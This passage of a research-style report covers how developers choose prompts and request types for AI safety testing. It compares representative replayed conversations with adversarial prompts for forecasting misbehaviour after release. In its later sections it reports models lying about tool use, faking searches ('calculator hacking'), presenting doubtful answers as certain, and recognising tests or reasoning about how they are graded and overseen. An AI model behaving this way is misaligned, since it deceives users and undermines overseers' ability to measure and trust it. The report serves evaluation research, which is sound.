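| Laboratory methods | 3 | 2 | – | 4 |
| Network security | 6 | 5 | 4 | – |

If the developer can test only one type, it should choose household chemicals, which has the lowest total distance to the others (1 + 2 + 5 = 8). If it can test two, it should add network security, which is far from everything else. This reduces the total to 3, compared with 5 if it added laboratory methods instead.

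Multiplying each group's distance by a weight accounts for differences in traffic or in the severity of a mistake. If mistakes about network security mattered three times as much, network security would become the best single type to test, with a weighted total of 15, compared with 18 for household chemicals.

The solution estimates the effect in each untested group using only the result from its nearest tested neighbour, even when other results are available. Averaging several results would reduce random error but bring in evidence from less similar groups. When effects can differ greatly between groups, the error from using less similar groups outweighs the reduction in random error.

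Egami and Lee's synthetic purposive sampling combines results from different sites, which it picks so that weighted averages of their characteristics closely match those of the places of interest. Montiel Olea and colleagues compare the methods on a survey about immigration in 15 European countries, of which a researcher can choose six. For the United Kingdom, the k-median method uses only the result from France, while synthetic purposive sampling uses a weighted average of the results from the Netherlands, Germany and the Czech Republic, with a weight of 0.74 on the Netherlands.

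A weighted average predicts well if effects change steadily with the characteristics. But if a programme works best in middle-income places, averaging results from a rich place and a poor one will underestimate its effect in a middle-income place.

The methods also disagree about the mobile-money study, where each chooses a different pair of routes in Bangladesh. Gechter and colleagues' pair ranks 455th out of 820 possible pairs on the k-median measure, although its total distance is only 17% above the lowest. Synthetic purposive sampling's pair includes the route between Dhaka and Gopalganj, which Gechter and colleagues place among the five worst to test alone.

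Much of the disagreement is about which sites are similar. The single route that Gechter and colleagues prefer is fairly central in distance and income, but it falls outside the middle half of routes on 10 of the 13 characteristics that Montiel Olea and colleagues compare. Their distance measure weights all 13 equally, whereas the economic model gives more weight to those that should affect how migrants send money. A developer choosing "typical" types of request would also have to decide what counts as similar, and could check whether a different measure of similarity would change its choice.

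Data can help set the limits, but only a little when there are few tested sites. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, point out that there are often fewer sites than site characteristics that affect the result. They calculate a range for an untested site's effect under different assumptions about how to extrapolate. They illustrate this with microcredit experiments from several countries, leaving out one country at a time and calculating its range from the others.

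### Would random selection do better?

The k-median result applies only to sites chosen deliberately. As in the debate about random assignment, choosing sites at random can reduce worst-case regret only if the worst case is fixed before the draw.

Montiel Olea and colleagues give an extreme example with two sites and one experiment, which perfectly reveals the effect at the site where it is run. A fixed choice always leaves the same site untested, so in the worst case all the uncertainty is about that site. The fixed choice's worst-case regret is 60% higher than that of the best random choice. They describe the example as carefully rigged against deliberate selection, because the two sites are interchangeable and the experiment covers half of them.

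They also prove that a lottery can't help if the chosen sites already include the nearest possible neighbour of every site that matters. That condition is hard to meet with few experiments. No single route meets it in the Bangladesh data, but related work by some of the same researchers suggests that choosing the most representative route is still close to optimal. The best lotteries they found gave the routes very unequal chances.

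As with assignment, drawing some of the types by lottery could still reassure an outside regulator, who may doubt the developer's measure of similarity. This would reduce accuracy only slightly if the alternatives are nearly as informative as the types the developer would have chosen.

### When a small test decides whether research continues

The previous methods assume that policymakers use whatever evidence they get. Many research programmes are stricter and move a treatment to a larger study only if a small pilot finds a statistically significant benefit. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) studies how to choose the pilot's participants under this rule.

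In Li and colleagues' model, a treatment that passes a pilot goes on to a larger trial, and if it passes that too, the whole target population receives it. They find that, to maximize the expected improvement in that population, a sufficiently small pilot should recruit from just one subgroup, whereas a very large one should match the population's makeup.

The reason is the balance between signal and noise. The pilot's test statistic is

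√n × (average effect in the sample) + random noise

where n is the sample size and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With a small n, noise dominates and most effective treatments fail. The designer's best hope is to make the first term large for treatments that are worth adopting.

If every participant costs the same, the budget fixes n and only the average can change. An average over several groups can't be higher than the value for the best group, so mixing groups weakens the signal. If costs differ, a budget of b buys b/c participants from a group that costs c per person. The signal is then proportional to √(b/c), so a group that costs four times as much per person has to be twice as valuable to be worth choosing.

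A large pilot has almost no sampling noise, so its remaining errors come from measuring the wrong population. If a treatment helps the tested subgroup but harms most other people, testing more of that subgroup makes the treatment more likely to pass. A representative sample of everyone the decision covers avoids this error.

For a small pilot, Li and colleagues rank the groups with an index. If the follow-up trial is representative and the treatment isn't expected to do harm overall, the index is proportional to

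[W × (expected effect in the group) + (covariance of the group's effect with the population's effect)] / √(cost per participant)

W is a positive number that is the same for every group. The three parts are how promising the group is, how well its effect predicts the population's, and how cheap it is to recruit. If effects hardly vary between groups, researchers should use the group that is cheapest to recruit. If effects vary but nobody knows which group will benefit most, larger groups have an advantage because they make up more of the population.

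Li and colleagues illustrate the result with a real trial of a programme that teaches teenagers they can develop their intelligence. The trial covered 6,320 lower-achieving students in a representative sample of American schools. Li and colleagues simulated a pilot that could have preceded the trial, dividing schools into six types by achievement and by how supportive students were of one another. Theory suggested that the programme would work best in supportive schools with medium achievement.

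| Students in the simulated pilot | Best design |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 323 | Only the most promising type of school |
| 323 to 823 | A mixture, but the most promising type alone still beats a representative sample |
| More than 823 | A representative sample beats the most promising type alone |
| More than about 2,000 | A representative sample is close to optimal |

These thresholds depend on the assumed beliefs. The simulation assumes that effects in different school types have a correlation of 0.5 and that all students cost the same to recruit. It also leaves out the fixed cost of working with a new school, which would be another reason to concentrate small pilots in fewer schools.

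The difference in sample size is even larger in the running example, where 50 hostile prompts per version would give the safeguard about an 85% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. A random sample of user requests would need more than 100,000 prompts per version for the same chance. A developer screening ten draft safeguards therefore has good reason to start with hostile prompts.

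The follow-up is essential, though, because a safeguard that blocked every recipe would also pass the hostile pilot. In Li and colleagues' model, a large representative trial catches such mistakes before anyone adopts the treatment. A developer who releases the safeguard straight after the pilot loses that protection. Without the follow-up, a very small test should still concentrate on one group, but the choice of group should depend more on how well results from that group predict the effect on everyone.

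Li and colleagues' result describes what a researcher should do when someone else imposes a significance test, and they don't defend such tests as a way to make decisions. Gechter and colleagues' policymaker can act on weak evidence without passing a threshold, so a small budget gives the policymaker no similar reason to pursue the largest effect. Li and colleagues also cite a worst-case design by Hu and colleagues whose form doesn't change with the budget, and they attribute this to the absence of a significance test.

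### Comparing several treatments

If the developer has several candidate safeguards instead of one, it has to decide how much to test each safeguard as well as each group. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, study experiments run in waves, where early results can change how treatments are assigned later. The aim is to choose the best treatment at the end, so an accurate estimate for a clearly inferior treatment has no value.

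Thompson sampling gives each treatment a share of the next wave equal to p, its current probability of being the best. This works well when participants' own outcomes matter, because most of them soon get the leading treatment. But it can leave too few observations on the next-best treatments. Kasy and Sautmann's method, exploration sampling, instead makes each share proportional to p(1 − p).

Here is how the two methods would divide the next wave between four safeguards.

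| Safeguard | Probability of being the best | Share under Thompson sampling | Share under exploration sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 49% |
| B | 6% | 6% | 30% |
| C | 3% | 3% | 16% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 5% |

Exploration sampling gives B five times as many prompts because B is most likely to overturn the choice of A. Gechter and colleagues favour marginal sites for a similar reason. A red team has even less need than a medical trial to favour the current leader, since a harmful response to a test prompt usually hurts nobody.

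Like other assignment methods, exploration sampling can't correct for how testers selected the prompts. On a red-team set, it would find the best safeguard for those prompts, which may not be the best one for users.

Adaptive and optimised designs can also perform worse than simpler ones when their assumptions don't fit the data. AExGym, a set of adaptive-experiment test problems built from real datasets, includes a case where uniform sampling beat an optimal design. A developer can guard against this by simulating its design on past test results before using it, and by dividing part of the test budget evenly among the groups.

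### How types of use differ from sites

Field researchers can recruit a random sample of people within each site, so their estimates are right on average for that site. A red team that writes its own prompts about laboratory methods isn't randomly sampling what users ask, so its estimate may be wrong even for that type of prompt.

Montiel Olea and colleagues' model can allow for such a gap, because it gives each site one effect during the experiment and another after the policy goes live. In their Bangladesh calculation, they assume that the largest possible difference between these two effects is slightly smaller than the largest possible difference between a site and its nearest neighbor. In red-teaming, testers' and users' prompts of the same type could easily differ more than two types differ from each other. If so, choosing the types carefully would achieve little, and the developer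 would do better to spend its budget collecting real user prompts.

Attackers can also move between types of use much more easily than families can move between districts. Gechter and colleagues assume that the programme's effect at one site doesn't depend on where else it runs. Suppose attackers make 50 attempts through coding requests and 50 through chemistry requests, and 20% of each succeed. A safeguard that lowers the success rate for coding requests to 2% would cut total successes from 20 to 11 if attackers didn't change their behaviour. If they moved all their attempts to chemistry, the total would stay at 20. Separate tests of the two types would not reveal this, so the developer would need to let testers attack the whole system and choose which types of request to use.

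The types also differ far more in size than the routes do. Gechter and colleagues count every route equally, which is reasonable when each could host a similar programme. In the running example, ordinary requests outnumber hostile ones 970 to one, so the ranking of types depends heavily on how the developer weights traffic and severity.

Cost limits some red-teaming less than it limits field experiments. Once an automated attacker works, adding another type of request may cost little, so the developer can test every type it has thought of instead of selecting a few. Site selection is more relevant to expert red-teaming, where each new subject requires different specialists, much as each new district in a field experiment requires another survey team.

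Finally, Gechter and colleagues started with a complete list of candidate routes. Nobody has a complete list of the ways people will use or attack a chatbot, and none of these methods can select a type that isn't on the list. Some testers therefore need freedom to explore outside the planned groups, even if their results can't support an estimate for any of those groups.

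## Representative and adversarial prompts compared on real releases

OpenAI has tested whether ordinary user prompts or deliberately difficult ones better predict how often a new model will misbehave with users. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from both kinds of prompts with what happened after the release of four OpenAI models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in the versions that reason before answering.

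### Replaying past conversations

To simulate a release, the researchers have the new model write the next reply at randomly chosen points in users' recent conversations with the current model. A judge, another OpenAI model, then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine are misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tool use. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the same judge checks the new model's live conversations.

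The new study slightly refines the misalignment categories from a predecessor of this method, which three members of the team published in December 2025. It covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats. If people planning misuse prefer settings that leave less of a record, the measured rates are too low for ChatGPT as a whole.

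The forecast and the outcome both rely on the same judge, so many of its mistakes affect both equally. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the researchers can predict how much the judge will flag, which may differ from how much harm users experience.

### Converting hard-prompt scores into user rates

The rival forecast comes from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI uses models' scores on these prompts in its system cards and launch decisions. The prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, all of them categories of disallowed content.

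A failure rate on these prompts is far higher than the rate among users, so Williams and colleagues had to convert it. For each category, they fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models:

log(live rate) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

They then used GPT-5.4's failure rate to forecast its live rate. They added half a failure to each failure count and one to each total to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

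This is a transport method. It assumes that the relationship between the failure rates on test prompts and user prompts stays the same from one model to the next, whereas reweighting assumes that test and user prompts of the same type fail equally often. It also needs failure rates from live use of several earlier models, so a developer releasing its first product couldn't use it.

Three models are very few for estimating two unknowns. For hate, the published figures give an α of about 0.16, so tripling the failure rate on the hard prompts would raise the forecast by only about a fifth. For violent wrongdoing, α is about −0.6, so a model that did worse on the hard prompts would get a lower forecast for users, which makes sense only as an accident of the three data points.

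The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. The last three columns are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Forecast from Challenging Prompts | Forecast from simulation | Live rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
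| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

In the categories where the hard set produced any failures, its failure rate was about 60 to 1,200 times the live rate. The categories also ranked differently. Graphic violence was second on the hard set but fifth among users, while sexual content was third on the hard set and first among users. A developer that used the raw hard-set scores to set priorities would have put these categories in the wrong order.

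Simulation was closer to the live rate in six of the nine categories. Its clearest advantage was in non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt and the converted forecast was 16 times too low. But simulation underestimated six of the nine rates, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates in a release decision.

### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

A developer may only want to know whether a new model will be better or worse than the last one. The researchers could predict this without the fitted line, by checking whether the failure rate on Challenging Prompts had gone up or down. Nine categories and three new releases gave them 27 changes to predict.

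| Size of the change in the live rate | Number of cases | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Williams and colleagues emphasise the larger changes, where simulation was right 92% of the time and Challenging Prompts 54%. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties. All four models passed every extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change, while the live rate per 100,000 rose from 0.1 to 2.0, fell to 0.8 and rose again to 4.6. These ties can fairly be counted as misses, since the developer learned nothing from the test. But they occurred because the test had become too easy, not because it predicted the wrong direction, and harder extremism prompts might have solved that problem.

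Without the ties, simulation correctly predicted the direction of nine of the ten larger changes, and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted seven. Both wrongly predicted that sexual content would become rarer with GPT-5.2. Their predictions differed only twice, both times about violent wrongdoing, and simulation was right both times. Over all 24 cases without ties, simulation was right 17 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. The evidence that ordinary prompts predict direction better therefore comes almost entirely from two categories. A developer also can't focus on the larger changes in advance, because it learns which ones they are only after release.

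### Violent wrongdoing from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1

This category covers help with violent harm and related crimes. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the live failure rate fell by 44%, from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies, and the simulated rate fell by 45%, from 26.1 to 14.3. The failure rate on Challenging Prompts more than doubled, from 1.8% to 4.1%, so someone who read only that result would have wrongly concluded that the problem had grown.

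Both measurements can be correct. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 in every 100,000 user messages resemble the hard prompts. At the measured failure rates, harmful replies to these messages rise from 3.6 to 8.2 with the new model. If harmful replies to all other messages fall from 31.6 to 11.5, the total falls from 35.2 to 19.7. The total falls because the new model does much better on milder requests, which cause most of the harmful replies.

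Chance may also have contributed. If the set had 300 violent prompts, the two failure rates would represent about 5 and 12 failures, and two equally safe models would differ by that much around one time in ten. But the same thing happened with GPT-5.4, whose failure rate on the hard prompts rose from 2.1% to 2.9% while its live rate fell from 24.9 to 15.9.

The hard-prompt result is still useful. If the requests that GPT-5.1 handled worse were also the most dangerous, the developer should care about them even though total violations fell. The total can't show whether they were the most dangerous, because it gives every violation the same weight.

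### Simulation against assuming no change

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the simulated and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so these figures are less impressive than they look. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for simulation and about 0.87 for simply assuming that GPT-5.2's live rates would continue. Both methods have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

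Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test of this comparison. They gave each forecast a penalty of

−[k × log(p) + (1 − k) × log(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and k is the live rate, and averaged the penalties over the 20 categories. Simulation had the lower penalty in 11 categories, but its average was slightly higher, so the test gave no support to the claim that it forecasts better than assuming no change.

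Common kinds of misbehaviour dominate this average. For fabricated facts, simulation forecast 127 per 100,000, while the live rate was 322 and the previous rate had been 268. Without that category, simulation would have the better average. Its forecast for lying about tools was much closer, at 198 against a live rate of 207, when the previous rate was only 65. Simulation was generally more useful where the rate had changed. It was more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

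The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11 to 1.7 per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

### Corrections after the results were known

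The formal comparison with Challenging Prompts favoured simulation, but the team's later revisions and corrections make that result less convincing. The team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. It then found two mistakes. One had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts less accurate, and the other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting them improved the results of both methods compared with simulation.

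| Version of the analysis | Categories won against no change | p-value | Categories won against Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March forecasts, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts, before seeing the results | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from reversing the sign of each category's difference in every possible combination. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and in the final analysis 24 of them favoured simulation at least as strongly as the real result, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047. That is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues caution against calling the result confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts available before GPT-5.4's release, which could have informed the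 decision, didn't beat Challenging Prompts by a statistically significant margin.

The comparison also doesn't directly test random prompts against red-teaming, because Challenging Prompts come from real users and no attacker adapted them to the new model. A red team's prompts could be further from ordinary use. A better conversion method than a line through three points might also improve forecasts from either source.

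### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users send different prompts to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the live model works. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own live conversations. The two errors multiply:

forecast / live rate = (simulated rate on GPT-5.2's prompts / simulated rate on GPT-5.4's prompts) × (simulated rate on GPT-5.4's prompts / live rate)

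The first fraction measures the effect of changing the prompts, and the second measures the effect of unrealistic conditions. If one is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel.

Unrealistic conditions caused most of the largest errors, including most of the miss on calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated their test replies and the software that serves users, and they have since fixed it. The stability premise of transport failed more badly than the premise about traffic shares, even though the prompts came from real users.

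The effect of changing prompts may not stay this small for later models. These models were successive versions of one product, released a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with substantially new abilities. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between models. Changes to the model's hidden instructions may explain some of that variation, but the finding suggests developers should sample the most recent traffic.

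If unrealistic conditions distort the old and new models' results by the same factor, a developer can cancel the distortion by using the ratio of their simulated rates, as it could with a safeguard's effect. It multiplies the old model's live rate by the new model's simulated rate divided by the old model's simulated rate. For hate, this gives 17.8 × (25.1 / 14.3), or about 31 per 100,000, which is closer to the new model's live rate of 39.0 than either the ordinary simulation forecast of 25.1 or the old live rate of 17.8. Over the nine disallowed-content categories for GPT-5.4, the ratio method is off by a median factor of about 1.25, compared with 1.5 for ordinary simulation and 1.35 for assuming no change. This calculation uses hindsight and covers only nine categories, so it justifies testing the method on later releases but doesn't prove that it works better.

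### New and rare failures

Random conversations can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI hadn't been tracking calculator hacking when it first appeared in GPT-5.1. An automated search over simulated GPT-5.1 conversations later found the problem, so the method could have caught it before release. This is only one case, though, and the misbehaviour was relatively common.

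For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 live conversations found no new type of misaligned behaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new type occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. They assume that there were at most ten new types and that the search finds any type with at least ten examples in the sample.

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which excludes failures as rare as the one-in-ten-million example given earlier. It regards simulation as a complement to red-teaming, not a replacement.

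### Measuring whether models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues tested whether replayed conversations avoid the problem of models behaving differently when they recognise a test. They used three measures on GPT-5.2. For the first, a separate copy of the model classified each conversation as real use or a test. The other two used automated monitors to check the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any thoughts about how it would be graded or overseen, which the researchers call metagaming.

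| Measure | Live conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% on alignment tests, 0% on ability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The traditional tests were easy to recognize as tests because of formats such as exam-style questions. Challenging Prompts come from real conversations and weren't among those tests, so test recognition probably doesn't explain why simulation predicted violent wrongdoing better than they did.

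Explicit suspicion of being tested was slightly less common in simulation than in real use. One reply in a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues attributes this to unexpected events, such as tool error messages, which can make a model suspect a test even when it is talking to a real user.

Simulation is harder when the model works as an agent, because it may edit files or use outside services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the tool simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of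 the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

Results for a newer model were less reassuring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and the judge classified its simulated work as real 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original conversations. Several other models produced the original conversations, so the gap reflects differences between models as well as any lack of realism. By contrast, the rates of metagaming in live use and simulation were almost identical.

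Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the tasks where Astra mentioned a test, but this check can't detect suspicion of being tested that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

### Public conversations as a substitute

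Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to older models. Estimates from this data were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would have the lower rate were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

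Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but a release decision could easily depend on a smaller difference. WildChat conversations did reproduce GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the live one, even though they predate that failure.

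The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents than for the rest. WildChat contains few conversations involving agents. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Replaying more WildChat conversations wouldn't correct this gap in coverage.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a doubtful answer as certain, became about three times larger.

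They also used WildChat to compare models from four companies. A judge checked replies to 10,000 prompts for any misaligned behaviour, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which ordered 53 of the 55 possible pairs the same way.

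This is the best evidence here that representative and adversarial prompts can lead to the same conclusion, but the researchers had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. They suggest that the results may agree because ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also affects serious misbehaviour, or because common, minor failures largely determine Petri's overall scores. If the second explanation is right, the agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious harm. A shared ranking could also help a developer choose the safer of two models, but it doesn't show how often either one misbehaves, so it can't establish whether either is safe enough.

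### Later releases

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) again reports both kinds of result. The model failed 17.8% of the challenging harassment prompts, while a simulation predicted violations in 0.056% of replies to users, a rate about 320 times lower. The prediction does not account for OpenAI's other safeguards, and the company acknowledged that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

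The same card shows how a hard test can raise a false alarm. Failures on hate prompts appeared to rise from 5.7% with GPT-5.4 to 13.2% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the increase came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulated rates for the old and new models, rather than a simulated rate with a live one. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, the rates were off by a median factor of only 1.2. OpenAI forecast about the same overall amount of disallowed content for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-5.5. The forecasts differed significantly in only two categories, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and harmful responses about mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged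 categories would be expected to look significant by chance.

OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much after making them. The change also makes forecasts from different system cards hard to compare. The harassment forecast fell from 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but when OpenAI simulated both models in the same way, harassment wasn't one of the two significant changes. Most of the apparent improvement probably comes from the change in simulation.

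In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the greater attention to real traffic because hateful statements obtained with a jailbreak matter little if they are rare in practice. That reasoning works for hateful statements, but not for harms so severe that a single case would be a disaster.

All these comparisons come from OpenAI, which chose the prompts, ran the judges and holds the private conversations. Another developer could replicate them by replaying its own traffic and publishing both its forecasts and its scores on hard prompts before release.

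Hard prompts and live use also gave different results for an August 2026 update. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports on long simulated conversations with deliberately difficult users. On self-harm, the share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% with the previous default ChatGPT model to 9.9% with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. However, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in online experiments. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the discrepancy.

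OpenAI reported the online result without rates or sample sizes. If the live rate was about 4 per 100,000 replies, as it was for GPT-5.4, an experiment would need roughly 200,000 replies from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a threefold rise. With far fewer replies, finding no increase would be weak evidence that users were as safe as before. Even a large experiment could miss a rise confined to the few users whose conversations resemble the difficult ones in the test.
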